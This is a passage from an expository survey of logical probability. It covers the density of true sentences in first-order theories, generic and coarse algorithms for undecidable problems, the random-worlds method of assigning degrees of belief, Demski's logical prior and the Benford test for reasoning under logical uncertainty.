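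An equality sign breaks the symmetry because taking the complement of R does not change which elements are equal. The sentences ∀x (x = x) and ∃x (x = x) are duals, but both are true. In Bendkowski's notation with an equality sign added, the four shortest sentences are these two together with ∀x R(x,x) and ∃x R(x,x), and all but ∀x R(x,x) are almost surely true. Adding ≠ with the same weight as = and exchanging the two would restore the symmetry.

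Equality adds nothing to what the language can express about large random structures, because almost surely x and y are equal exactly when R(z,x) and R(z,y) hold for the same elements z. Forbidding pairs (x,x) would also break the symmetry, since both ∀x R(x,x) and ∃x R(x,x) would then be false.

### When one can compute a density

Without such a symmetry, one can still compute a density with generating functions if the formulas fall into finitely many equivalence classes. Implication formulas in two variables fall into six classes, and Kostrzycka and Zaionc solve the resulting system of equations exactly. The modal logic S5 has eight classes of formulas built from one variable with implication and "necessarily", and Kostrzycka and Zaionc give a numerical density of 0.6081.

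The almost-sure theory also has finitely many classes if sentences may use only k variable names, which different quantifiers can reuse. By Grädel's quantifier elimination, a formula's truth then depends only on the pattern of relations and equalities among k elements. So a density exists for each k, even with an equality sign, and is computable in principle.

When the number of variables is unlimited, Bendkowski's infinite chain of equations replaces the finite system. In the almost-sure theory of one binary relation, formulas with up to 0, 1, 2 and 3 free variables fall into 2, 4, 262,144 and about 10¹⁶⁹ equivalence classes, respectively. The duality argument gives a density of 1/2 without solving any of these equations, but it is not a general method.

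In a decidable theory, an algorithm can check all sentences of any given size and compute the exact share that is true, but it may still be impossible to determine how close that share is to the limit. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, prove that the densities of computable sets of whole numbers are exactly the numbers between 0 and 1 that are limits of computable sequences of fractions. Some of these numbers are not computable. One example is the number whose kth binary digit is 1 if the kth program halts and 0 otherwise. Running the programs for longer and longer produces fractions that converge to this number, but no algorithm can determine when a digit has reached its final value.

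Jockusch and Schupp count all numbers up to a bound, which corresponds to counting sentences of size at most n. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007) show in *Report on Generic Case Complexity* that if the share at exactly size n converges, the cumulative share converges to the same limit.

Completeness gives a better lower bound than the 0.002 for theorems of ZF. In a complete theory, negating a false sentence always gives a true one, so the argument that limited the density of theorems to at most 1/(1 + ρ) also applies to false sentences. With "not", "and" and "or" in Bendkowski's notation, the density of true sentences, if it exists, is therefore between about 0.20 and 0.80.

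### Presburger arithmetic

Presburger arithmetic is the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. For example, it contains the statement that every number is even or odd. Rybalov (2007), in *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, describes it as consistent, complete and decidable, but extremely hard to decide. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm decides every sentence of length n in fewer than 2^(2^(cn)) steps.

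The proof shows that short sentences about addition can describe very long computations. Suppose a formula expresses xy = z for all x below 2^(2ⁿ). Every x below the square of this bound has the form x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where all four numbers are below the old bound, so the old formula can be used to express products with x. A universal quantifier over the cases lets the new formula contain only one copy of the old one, so each squaring of the bound adds only a constant length. With several copies, the length would grow too fast. Further arguments give a formula of length proportional to n that describes about 2^(2ⁿ) steps of a computer.

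No one has found the density of true sentences, or even proved that it exists, for two standard decidable theories, Presburger arithmetic and the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Duality does not help with either, since the complement of the relation x + y = z is not addition.

Research on these theories has concentrated on how hard typical sentences are to decide. A set of sentences is generic if it has density 1, and strongly generic if the share of sentences outside it also shrinks quickly. Gilman and colleagues require this share to shrink faster than any power of 1/n, while other authors require it to shrink exponentially fast. *Generic complexity of first-order theories* (Rybalov, 2011) reviews results for Presburger arithmetic, the real numbers and undecidable theories. No exponential-time algorithm can decide Presburger arithmetic on any set of sentences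 that is strongly generic in the exponential sense.

Padding, as in the comparison of ZF and ZFC, explains why the speed of convergence matters. With τ a tautology and ψ any sentence, the padded copies of a sentence φ,

(τ ∨ ψ) → φ

share its truth value and together have positive density in a size model like Bendkowski's. Their share is roughly exponentially small in the length of φ, but it hardly changes as ψ gets longer. If the share of sentences that an algorithm leaves unanswered falls exponentially, it drops below the share of the copies once they are a fixed multiple of the length of φ. The algorithm must therefore answer at least one copy of that length. Trying all of them takes only exponential time, which would contradict Fischer and Rabin's bound.

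Deciding whether a system of equations over the natural numbers with addition has a solution is a small part of deciding Presburger arithmetic. *On the generic complexity of solving equations over natural numbers with addition* (2024) proves that this problem is NP-complete, but gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works on a generic set of systems. If the numbers include zero, no polynomial-time algorithm works on a strongly generic set, assuming that P ≠ NP and that randomness does not make more problems solvable in polynomial time.

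### Two ways to be almost always right

If an algorithm can list the axioms of a complete theory, as it can for the almost-sure theory, then a search for proofs can decide every sentence. A predictor for such a theory needs statistics only because the search may take too long. The true sentences of arithmetic also form a complete theory, but no algorithm can list axioms for it, so a predictor cannot rely on a search for proofs to decide every sentence.

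Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, distinguish two ways an algorithm can do well on a problem it cannot solve completely. A generic algorithm never gives a wrong answer and answers on a set of density 1, but it may run forever on other inputs. A coarse algorithm always answers and is wrong only on a set of density 0.

Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case, illustrates the first kind. An instance is a list of pairs of words (u₁,v₁), (u₂,v₂) and so on. The problem is to decide whether one can choose pairs, with repetition allowed, so that joining the chosen u's gives the same word as joining the chosen v's. In any solution, one word of the first chosen pair must begin with the other. The generic algorithm answers "no" if no pair in the list has this property, and otherwise gives no answer. With up to 20 pairs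 of words of up to 20 letters, it leaves at most about one instance in 1,200 unanswered.

A coarse algorithm can be even simpler and always give the same answer. In any infinite group with finitely many generators, almost no long word equals the identity, so an algorithm that always answers "not the identity" is wrong only on a set of density 0. For the almost-sure theory above, however, a constant answer is wrong exactly half the time.

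A set can have either kind of algorithm without having the other. Jockusch and Schupp construct a set of density 0 that has no generic algorithm, although always answering "no" is a coarse algorithm for it. They also construct a set with a generic algorithm but no coarse one. For each possible predictor, they reserve a block of numbers of positive density. Whenever the predictor has answered on a long enough initial part of its block, they give the unassigned numbers there the opposite status to the one it predicted. Any predictor that always answers is therefore wrong on at least half the numbers in longer and longer initial parts of its block. Meanwhile, they assign almost all other numbers without waiting for the predictor, so the generic algorithm can run the construction and answer once a number is assigned.

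### No never-wrong algorithm for an undecidable theory

Suppose a theory is undecidable and its language has a size model in which padded copies have positive density. Then no generic algorithm can recognise its theorems. If there were one, we could use it to decide any sentence φ:

1. Run the algorithm in parallel on all sentences (τ ∨ ψ) → φ.
2. Wait until it answers one of them. This must happen, since otherwise it would leave a set of positive density unanswered.
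3. Give the same answer for φ. This is correct, because each copy is provably equivalent to φ.

This would make the theory decidable after all.

The conclusion is an inference from Bendkowski's template lemma and an argument by Jockusch and Schupp, who sort the positive integers into blocks R₀, R₁, R₂, …, where Rₖ contains the numbers divisible by 2 exactly k times, so R₀ contains the odd numbers. For any set A, they let R(A) be the union of the blocks Rₖ with k in A. Every block has positive density (1/2 for R₀, 1/4 for R₁, and so on), so a generic algorithm for R(A) must answer on some number in each block. The answer on a number in Rₖ determines whether k is in A, so R(A) has a generic algorithm only if A is computable. In the inference, the padded copies of φ correspond to a block.

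Jockusch and Schupp credit the idea to an earlier proof about semigroups. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, call such techniques generic amplification and use them to find finitely presented semigroups whose word problem is undecidable on every generic set. Rybalov proves in *Generic undecidability of universal theories* (2019) that every undecidable universal theory remains undecidable for almost all inputs, and in *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2017) that formal arithmetic remains incomplete on every generic set of sentences. The incompleteness result follows immediately where the template lemma holds, because every generic set then contains padded copies of an undecidable sentence.

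Myasnikov and Rybalov also construct problems that are undecidable on every set that does not have density 0. Deciding whether a sentence is a theorem is not as hard as these problems, because an algorithm can output "theorem" for sentences of the form ψ ∨ τ and give no answer otherwise. This algorithm is never wrong, and it gives an answer on a set of positive density.

### No almost perfect predictor of arithmetical truth

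A predictor allowed to make mistakes is harder to rule out, because it might be wrong on the few copies we check. We can get around this by taking a majority vote.

The simplest setting is the theory of the hereditarily finite sets, which are the finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Bendkowski's lemma applies to its language, whose only non-logical symbol is ∈, and its true sentences are as complex as those of arithmetic because we can translate between the two. Suppose a computable predictor labels every sentence "true" or "false", and the share of sentences of size n that it labels wrongly tends to 0 as n grows. To judge whether φ is true, we run the predictor on every sentence of size n of the form (τ ∨ ψ) → φ and take the majority label.

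The copies of φ make up at least some fixed positive share c of the sentences at every large enough size. Once the predictor's share of errors stays below c/2, fewer than half of the copies can get a wrong answer, so the majority is right from then on. The majority answers therefore settle on the truth for every φ, but we do not know when, and it may happen later for longer φ because c is smaller.

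Truth would therefore be limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can make a sequence of guesses about each sentence that eventually stays correct. Every limit-computable set is definable in arithmetic, but by Alfred Tarski's theorem the set of true arithmetical sentences is not. So no computable predictor of arithmetical truth has error density 0 in this size model. This too is an inference from the template lemma, Tarski's theorem and Jockusch and Schupp's proof that R(A) has a coarse algorithm exactly when A is limit-computable.

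The other half of their proof shows that limit-computability of A is also sufficient for R(A) to be coarsely computable. Given a number n, the algorithm finds the block Rₖ that contains n and answers with the nth guess about whether k belongs to A. Only finitely many of these answers are wrong in each block. The total density of the blocks after the first m approaches 0 as m grows, so the errors have density 0.

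The same threshold limits what we can prove about theoremhood by majority voting. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are limit-computable, because an algorithm can guess "not a theorem" until it finds a proof and then switch to "theorem". The majority-vote argument therefore gives no contradiction and leaves open whether a coarse algorithm for theoremhood exists.

It also does not rule out a predictor of truth with a small but positive error rate. For R(A), such predictors exist no matter how complex A is. A predictor that stores the correct answers for the first ten blocks and guesses on the rest is wrong on at most one number in 1,024. For sentences, the classes of padded copies are much smaller and don't cover the language as neatly, so the same method does not obviously work.

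### Why the halting problem can be easier

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove a result that seems to conflict with all this. They consider Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols while moving along a tape, which here is infinite only to the right. Each machine has n states and starts at the left end of the tape. Its program has one instruction for each state and each symbol, 0 or 1, specifying a symbol to write, a move left or right, and a new state or "halt". There are (4(n + 1))^(2n) such programs.

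The algorithm runs a program until the program halts, falls off the left end of the tape or repeats a state. It answers "halts" in the first case and "does not halt" in the second, and in the third it stops without answering.

Almost every large program falls off the tape. When n is large, the first steps of a random program almost always lead to states it has not visited before. Half of the programs that reach a new state move left from it and half move right, so the head moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end eventually falls off with probability 1. Half of the walks fall off on the first step, about 8 per cent are still on the tape after 100 steps, and about 0.8 per cent are after 10,000. If n is large enough, most programs still on the tape after 10,000 steps have not repeated a state.

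One can pad programs as well as sentences, but in this model the padded copies of a given program are rare. Given a program with m states, we can add n − m states that it never reaches, and its behaviour stays the same whatever the new instructions are. But the original 2m instructions must stay fixed, and each has 4(n + 1) possible values, so the copies make up only (4(n + 1))^(−2m) of all n-state programs. This share tends to 0 as n grows, so a generic algorithm can skip every copy.

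However, the share of unanswered programs falls only like a power of 1/n. If it fell faster than every such power, the algorithm would have to answer some copy of each program, and we could use it to solve the halting problem. This is consistent with Myasnikov and Rybalov's theorem that the halting problem is undecidable on every strongly generic set. Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm leaves at least a fraction 1/(2(n + 1)) of all programs unanswered, because that fraction move right on the first step and remain in the starting state, which already counts as a repetition.

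A programming language with comments behaves more like the language of sentences. Adding a comment of any length leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If the comment may contain any characters, the commented copies of each program keep a positive share of all programs as length increases, so no generic algorithm can solve the halting problem for that language.

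Hamkins and Miasnikov call the dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Their proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because the head can never fall off the end, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described that case as open in 2015. An algorithm that decides halting for a smaller share of programs works on either kind of tape. It identifies programs in which no instruction leads to "halt", and which therefore cannot halt. The share of such programs tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent.

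## Degrees of belief from counting models

A reasoner who cannot settle whether a sentence is true can still assign it a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. One way to choose this number is to consider the finite structures of a given size in which everything the reasoner knows is true, and take the limit of the fraction in which the sentence is also true as the size grows. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) develop this idea as the "random-worlds method" in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*.

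### From a statistic to a single case

Suppose a doctor knows that Eric has jaundice and that about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. How strongly should the doctor believe that Eric has hepatitis? The method uses a first-order language that can also express proportions. They are approximate, because "exactly 80 per cent" would imply that the number of jaundiced patients is a multiple of five. For structures with N elements, the degree of belief in φ given premises K is

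[number of structures in which φ and K are true] ÷ [number of structures in which K is true].

One lets N go to infinity and then lets the tolerance in "about" shrink to 0.

We can find the value for Eric by grouping the structures that satisfy the premises so that those in a group differ only in which element "Eric" refers to. In a group with 1,000 jaundiced elements, 800 of which have hepatitis, "Eric" can refer to any of the 1,000, so Eric has hepatitis in 800 of the group's 1,000 structures. Every group gives about 0.8, so the degree of belief is 0.8.

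The value stays at 0.8 when many other facts are added, for example that at most 5 per cent of all patients have hepatitis, that another patient, Tom, has it, or that Eric is tall. It rises to 1 if the premises also state that nearly all patients with both jaundice and fever have hepatitis and that Eric has a fever. Older theories of statistical inference needed a special rule to prefer the narrowest class with known statistics. In a wide range of cases, counting structures gives this preference without such a rule, which is the best argument for the method.

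Counting also gives an answer when the premises only limit a proportion. Suppose at most about 30 per cent of all elements have property Q. Among structures with 1,000 elements, those in which 300 elements have Q are about 6,000 times as numerous as those in which 290 do, so in nearly all structures that satisfy the premise, the proportion with Q is close to 30 per cent. The degree of belief that a named element has Q is therefore 0.3. Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994), in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, connect such cases with the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most even distribution that the premises allow. The connection is limited to languages in which every relation symbol stands for a property of single elements.

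Logically equivalent premises always give the same degrees of belief, so unlike densities, degrees of belief don't depend on notation, but they do depend on vocabulary. If "white" is the only property in the language, a named object is white with probability 1/2. If we add "red" and "blue" and stipulate that everything not white is exactly one of these, the probability falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object.

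### Universal laws get probability 0

Without premises, the zero-one law gives every first-order sentence that contains no names a degree of belief of 0 or 1. For example, "R is symmetric" is true with probability 2^(−N(N−1)/2), which is about one in 35 trillion for ten elements and tends to 0 as N grows, so its degree of belief is 0. A universal law (a sentence that begins with "for all" and has no other kind of quantifier) gets 1 if it is valid. Otherwise it fails in some finite structure and gets 0, because almost every large structure contains a copy of that structure.

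Evidence does not make the law that R is symmetric more probable. If we check a thousand pairs and find R symmetric on all of them, the other pairs are still independent coin tosses, so the law still has probability 0.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had run into both problems by the early 1950s. According to *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021), he proved the zero-one law for languages with only one-place properties well before the general theorem was proved. Bacchus and colleagues note that he apparently lost enthusiasm for weighting all structures equally because it rules out learning. Under equal weighting, the next raven is black with probability 1/2 even after a thousand black ravens have been observed.

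Carnap's alternative, in the case of one property, gives equal weight to each possible number of black ravens. After k black ravens in a row, the next is black with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), but all N ravens are black with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1). If 1,000 ravens out of a million have been observed and all were black, the next is black with probability 99.9 per cent, and all million are black with probability 0.1 per cent. For any fixed k, the probability that all N are black tends to 0 as N goes to infinity. Carnap accepted this and argued that in practice we rely on a law holding in the next few instances, not in all of them.

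Jaakko Hintikka replied in the 1960s that the zero comes from the choice of weights. His method first divides the probability among the possible answers to the question of which kinds of thing exist, and only then among structures. For ravens there are three answers: only black ones, only non-black ones, or both. Give each a probability of 1/3, and let colours be coin tosses if both kinds exist. In a very large population, after k black ravens the law "all ravens are black" has probability

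1 ÷ (1 + 2^(−k)),

which is 0.999 after ten. Hintikka's choice is no more a matter of logic than Carnap's. Someone has to decide how much probability the laws get at the start, and Hintikka's later system has a parameter for this, one extreme of which restores Carnap's zero.

Bacchus and colleagues also tried a variant that learns from samples, in which each property has an unknown propensity to occur. But it learns too readily, so that "all giraffes are tall" leads to the conclusion that almost everything is tall.

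### Premises of probability 0

Conditioning on a premise with limiting probability 1 leaves every sentence's limiting probability unchanged. But if the premise has limiting probability 0, the degree of belief is a ratio of two numbers that both tend to 0, and the zero-one law does not determine the limit of such a ratio. Suppose the premise is "exactly one element has property P" and the sentence is "some element has both P and Q". In a domain of N elements, the premise has probability N/2^N, which tends to 0. Given the premise, the sentence has probability 1/2 at every size, because its truth depends on whether that one element has Q. The premise has the same effect as adding a name to the language, because it singles out an element whose other properties remain random.

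The zero-one law still holds under some other premises of probability 0. Kevin Compton proved this for partial orders. The law fails for perfect graphs. A graph is perfect if, in it and in every graph obtained from it by deleting vertices, the number of colours needed to give joined vertices different colours equals the size of the largest group of mutually joined vertices. *The first order convergence law fails for random perfect graphs* (2017) reports that the probability that some vertices of a random perfect graph, with all the edges among them, form a given fixed graph tends to 0, 1/2 or 1, and that the probabilities of some other first-order sentences have no limit.

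With a binary relation, a simple premise can prevent the limit from existing. Suppose the premise is that < is a linear order, the first element has P, and exactly one of any two neighbours has P. Then "the last element has P" is true in every model of odd size and false in every model of even size.

Averaging over sizes to get a value of 1/2 does not work for every premise. If the premise states that certain relations are addition and multiplication on the elements, a sentence can express that N has an even number of digits. The average over all sizes up to N is then 0.91 at N = 99, 0.09 at 999 and 0.91 again at 9,999. Grove, Halpern and Koller (1996), in *Asymptotic conditional probabilities*, prove that no reasonable notion of limit avoids the problem.

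They also prove that it is highly undecidable whether the conditional probability is defined, whether it has a limit, and whether the limit lies in a given interval. Trakhtenbrot's encoding of programs shows why. If the premise describes a complete run of a program in an initial part of a linear order, there are structures to count only if the program halts. An algorithm can find every limit when there are no premises, but with premises, a reasoner may have to solve the halting problem to know whether a degree of belief exists.

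### Probabilities over complete theories

One can also put a probability distribution directly on complete theories instead of taking limits over finite structures. The degree of belief in a sentence is then the probability that a randomly chosen complete theory contains it. These degrees of belief are logically coherent, so equivalent sentences get the same probability, and the probabilities of A and ¬A add up to 1. Every theorem gets probability 1, however hard it is to prove, so these distributions describe an ideal that a reasoner with limited time can only approximate.

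Logical consistency does not require such a distribution to treat universal laws sensibly. It may be certain of φ(t) for every name t and still doubt ∀x φ(x), because some object without a name could be an exception. Haim Gaifman's condition excludes this. If t₁, t₂, … are all the names, it requires

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim (n → ∞) P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)).

Suppose the law has prior probability p. After the first n instances have turned out true, its probability is p divided by the prior probability of those n instances. By Gaifman's condition the divisor tends to p, so if p is positive, the probability of the law tends to 1.

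Gaifman's condition does not help if p is 0. Coin tossing satisfies it, since 2^(−n) tends to 0, which is also the probability coin tossing gives the law. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore add the Cournot condition, whose strong form gives every satisfiable sentence a positive probability. They build distributions as a tree. They list all sentences, start with probability 1, and at the nth step divide each branch's probability between the nth sentence and its negation. If both are consistent with the branch, both get a positive share. Otherwise, the consistent one gets everything. To satisfy Gaifman's condition, a branch that denies "for all x, φ(x)" must also include a named counterexample.

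For arithmetic, Gaifman's condition leaves no room for uncertainty. The names are the numerals, and a calculation settles every sentence without quantifiers. If a distribution gives probability 1 to the true sentences of this kind, the condition fixes the probability of sentences with one quantifier at 0 or 1, then of those with two, and so on. The distribution therefore gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences true in the natural numbers. By Tarski's theorem, no algorithm can compute these probabilities, even as the limit of successive guesses.

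### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, gives up Gaifman's condition to get a prior that an algorithm can approximate. A process generates random sentences from a grammar forever, keeping each one if it is consistent with those already kept and discarding it otherwise. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it.

A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, which gives it probability 1. A consistent sentence σ has probability at least G(σ), the probability that the generator produces it first. "R is symmetric" therefore gets a positive probability, whereas the random-worlds method gives it probability 0.

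No algorithm can always decide whether a theory is consistent, so nobody can run this process exactly. Demski's approximation generates one random theory after another, spends longer and longer looking for contradictions in each, and records how often σ appears before ¬σ. This frequency converges to the prior probability, but you can't tell from the procedure how close it is at any stage.

The values depend heavily on the generator. Consider a toy language whose only sentences are p, ¬p, ¬¬p and so on. The generator adds a negation sign with probability q, then perhaps another with the same probability, and finally writes p. The first sentence drawn settles everything, and it makes p true if it has an even number of negation signs. The prior probability of p is therefore

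(1 − q)(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + q).

This is 0.67 if q is 1/2 and 0.91 if q is 1/10. If the language had a basic symbol for ¬p instead, the two statements would exchange probabilities. The calculation gives a kind of density, the share of sentences that make p true, weighted by how likely the generator is to draw them. The generator has the same role here as the size model has for densities.

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes an effect that Paul Christiano noticed. A reasoner is told that exactly 90 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements are true. Random worlds gives each statement a degree of belief of 0.9, for the same reason as in Eric's case. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement it reaches. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses it has used up the 10⁹⁹ permitted falsehoods and must declare the remaining statements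 true. It usually reaches statements with short descriptions first, so these have a probability of about 0.5. The prior therefore makes the simplest statements more likely to be false than the rest, even if they have nothing in common except their simplicity.

A later modification, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, samples programs that list sentences instead of sampling the sentences themselves. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in an incomplete proof sketch, that this version still fails to learn that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time. The reason given is that programs that have made no predictions so far have made no errors, and together they outweigh the programs that made a prediction for every toss.

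### The cost of believing true universal statements

One might expect a reasoner to approach certainty about a true universal statement about numbers (a Π₁ statement) as it sees more confirmed instances. At a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Demski proved that if computable probabilities converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions and tend to 1 for every true Π₁ statement, then they tend to arbitrarily low values for some short true Π₂ statements. The result appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

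A Π₁ statement, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", has the form "every number x passes the test", where the test is one that a computer can carry out. A Π₂ statement, such as "for every number there is a larger prime", has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y together pass the test", again with a computable test.

A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let Pₛ be the reasoner's probabilities at stage s. Using Gödel's method, we can construct a Π₂ sentence X which states that for every stage t there is a later stage s at which Pₛ(X) is below 1 per cent.

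1. Suppose X is false. Then from some stage t on, Pₛ(X) is always at least 1 per cent.
2. "Pₛ(X) is at least 1 per cent at every stage after t" is then a true Π₁ statement, so its probability tends to 1.
3. That statement implies that X is false. By coherence, the probability of X tends to 0, which contradicts step 1.

So X is true, which means its probability is below 1 per cent at infinitely many stages. Since the probability converges, its limit is at most 1 per cent. Replacing 1 per cent with a smaller number gives a true sentence that the reasoner believes even less.

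Demski's prior avoids this result because it does not become certain of every true Π₁ statement. If the axioms do not prove σ, then ¬σ is consistent with them and might be drawn first, so the probability of σ is at most 1 − G(¬σ). *An Untrollable Mathematician* uses such bounds in a later prior, so that nobody can push the probability of an undecided sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 by choosing which theorems to prove to the reasoner first.

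### Markov logic networks

The random-worlds method gives all structures the same probability. Markov logic networks, which AI researchers use to model objects and the relations between them, give higher probability to structures that satisfy soft constraints. Each constraint is a formula with a weight w ≥ 0, and every combination of elements that satisfies the formula multiplies a structure's probability by eʷ. If all weights are 0, all structures are equally probable, as in the random-worlds method.

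Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network*, analyse the networks with one property, "coloured", one directed relation, and constraints on pairs of elements. A single constraint shows what can happen. Let it be "x and y are both coloured or both uncoloured", with weight w. If k of n elements are coloured, k² + (n − k)² ordered pairs satisfy it, so the probability of having k coloured elements is proportional to

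C(n, k) · e^(w(k² + (n − k)²)).

The first factor is largest when half the elements are coloured, but it is never more than 2ⁿ. The exponent in the second factor grows like n², so for any positive w the second factor outweighs the first when n is large enough. The second factor is largest when all elements are coloured or none are. Each of these outcomes has limiting probability 1/2, and given either one, every first-order sentence has limiting probability 0 or 1, so all limits are 0, 1/2 or 1. The universal law "Everything is coloured" has limiting probability 1/2 here, but 0 under random worlds.

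In general, Tousinejad and Koponen calculate a polynomial f(α) of degree at most 2, which measures the total weight of the structures in which a share α of the elements is coloured. The outcome depends on where between 0 and 1 the polynomial is largest and on its slope there. For some single constraints with positive weight w, their criterion gives:

| Soft constraint on x and y | Coloured elements when n is large | First-order sentences |
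|---|---|---|
| none | about half | zero-one law |
| different colours (one coloured, one not) | about half | zero-one law |
| both coloured | all | zero-one law |
| same colour (both coloured or both not) | all or none, each with probability 1/2 | limits 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| not both coloured | about ln(n)/(2w) | some have no limit |

Since w can be arbitrarily small, tiny changes in the weights of a fixed list of constraints can determine whether a network has a zero-one law, a limit law or no limit law.

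This matters when someone fits a network to data about a few objects and uses it for many. If a limit law holds, the probability of any given sentence is nearly the same at all sufficiently large sizes, but the size at which the model was fitted may not be large enough. With the same-colour constraint and w = 0.01, "everything is coloured" has a probability of about one in six billion for 50 elements and 49 per cent for 500. The data from the smaller domain would contain no sign of this change.

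Other researchers try to keep the weights meaningful in large domains by dividing them by a number that depends on the domain size. Tousinejad and Koponen prove that, for their networks, dividing by the domain size n always produces a zero-one law, with limits that don't depend on the weights or the constraints. These limits must therefore be the same as when all weights are 0, which are the random-worlds limits. The sudden changes disappear, but in the limit, what the network learned from the data doesn't affect the probability of any first-order sentence.

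## Learning how often sentences of a kind are true

A reasoner with limited time can only approximate a prior over complete theories, and no computable predictor is right about almost all sentences of arithmetic in a size model like Bendkowski's. But as proofs and calculations settle more sentences, the reasoner can use the share of true sentences among the settled ones of some kind as evidence about the next sentence of that kind. The difficulty is deciding which sentences are of the same kind.

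### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum requirement for such a reasoner. It uses enormous numbers in arrow notation, in which one arrow stands for a power and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

3↑¹k = 3ᵏ,  3↑ⁿ1 = 3,  3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

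The test consists of the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is either true or false, but a reasoner without time to calculate which should give it probability log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, because all these numbers are powers of 3. The first digit of 3ᵐ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of m · log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2. Since log₁₀ 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as m increases, so the share of powers of 3 that begin with 1 tends to log₁₀ 2. Of the first hundred powers, 28 begin with 1.

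This is a case of Benford's law, which says that the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the astronomer Simon Newcomb found the formula after noticing that the front pages of a book of logarithms were the most worn. The physicist Frank Benford noticed the same pattern in 1938.

A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences tend to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. It must also take at most about T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps on φ_N, the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences of set theory. Here T is an increasing function between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. The number of arrows in the test sentences grows without limit, so the obvious calculation eventually takes too long.

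Demski's approximation keeps revising its estimate for one sentence, whereas a program in the Benford test gives each sentence a single estimate, and the limit is taken over the sequence of sentences. A program could pass with 0.301 built in, so the goal is a general method that derives the number.

### Irreducible patterns

The answer 0.301 would be poor if there were a quick way to tell which of the numbers begin with 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a kind of sequence that has no such shortcut. An infinite set S of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

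- The axioms of set theory, ZFC, prove or refute every sentence in S.
- Some program can tell within time T(N) whether φ_N belongs to S.
- There is a constant c such that no program can select sentences from S with a frequency of truth too far from p. More exactly, suppose a program of k bits, running for at most T(N) steps on each φ_N, selects at least m sentences from S, where m is at least 3. Then the share of theorems among the first m differs from p by less than c · k · √(log log m) ÷ √m.

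The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads deviates from its expected value in an endless series of coin tosses. Without the factor c · k, the bound is 0.12 for a hundred sentences and 0.0016 for a million. It allows larger deviations for longer programs, since a long program can contain a list of true sentences. If independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences in S were provable, S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

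Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. Even their frequency is a conjecture, because the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are so rare among the powers of 3 that they could all begin with 7 without affecting the frequency for powers of 3. In the published version of the paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the test presumes this frequency, and add that any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that satisfies Benford's law would work. One must also assume that no fast program can do better than the coin at predicting which sentences are true.

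### An algorithm that searches for a reference class

The algorithm in the paper, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Benford Learner* calls BenfordLearner, contains no information about digits. To estimate the probability of φ_N, it searches for a simple class of sentences that contains φ_N and has the same frequency of truth in all its easily recognised parts:

1. List the programs shorter than log N bits that accept N within time T(N). Each describes a class of sentences to which φ_N belongs.
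2. Choose a candidate probability P from 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. Choose one listed program X as the reference class and another, Y, as a possible objection to it. (X and Y may be the same.)
3. Go through the sentences from φ₁ to φ_N that belong to both classes, and spend up to T(N) steps on each, looking for a proof or a refutation. Stop at the first sentence that remains unsettled. Let Q be the number of settled sentences and F the share of them that are provable.
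4. Calculate a score, which is the larger of two numbers: the length of X, and |F − P| · √Q ÷ (length of Y · √(log log Q)).
5. For each P and Y, keep the lowest score that any X achieves. For each P, take the highest of these over all Y. Output the P for which the result is lowest.

A candidate P therefore does well if every objection can be answered with a simple reference class whose frequency is close to P. An objection counts for more if Y is short and many settled sentences support the objection.

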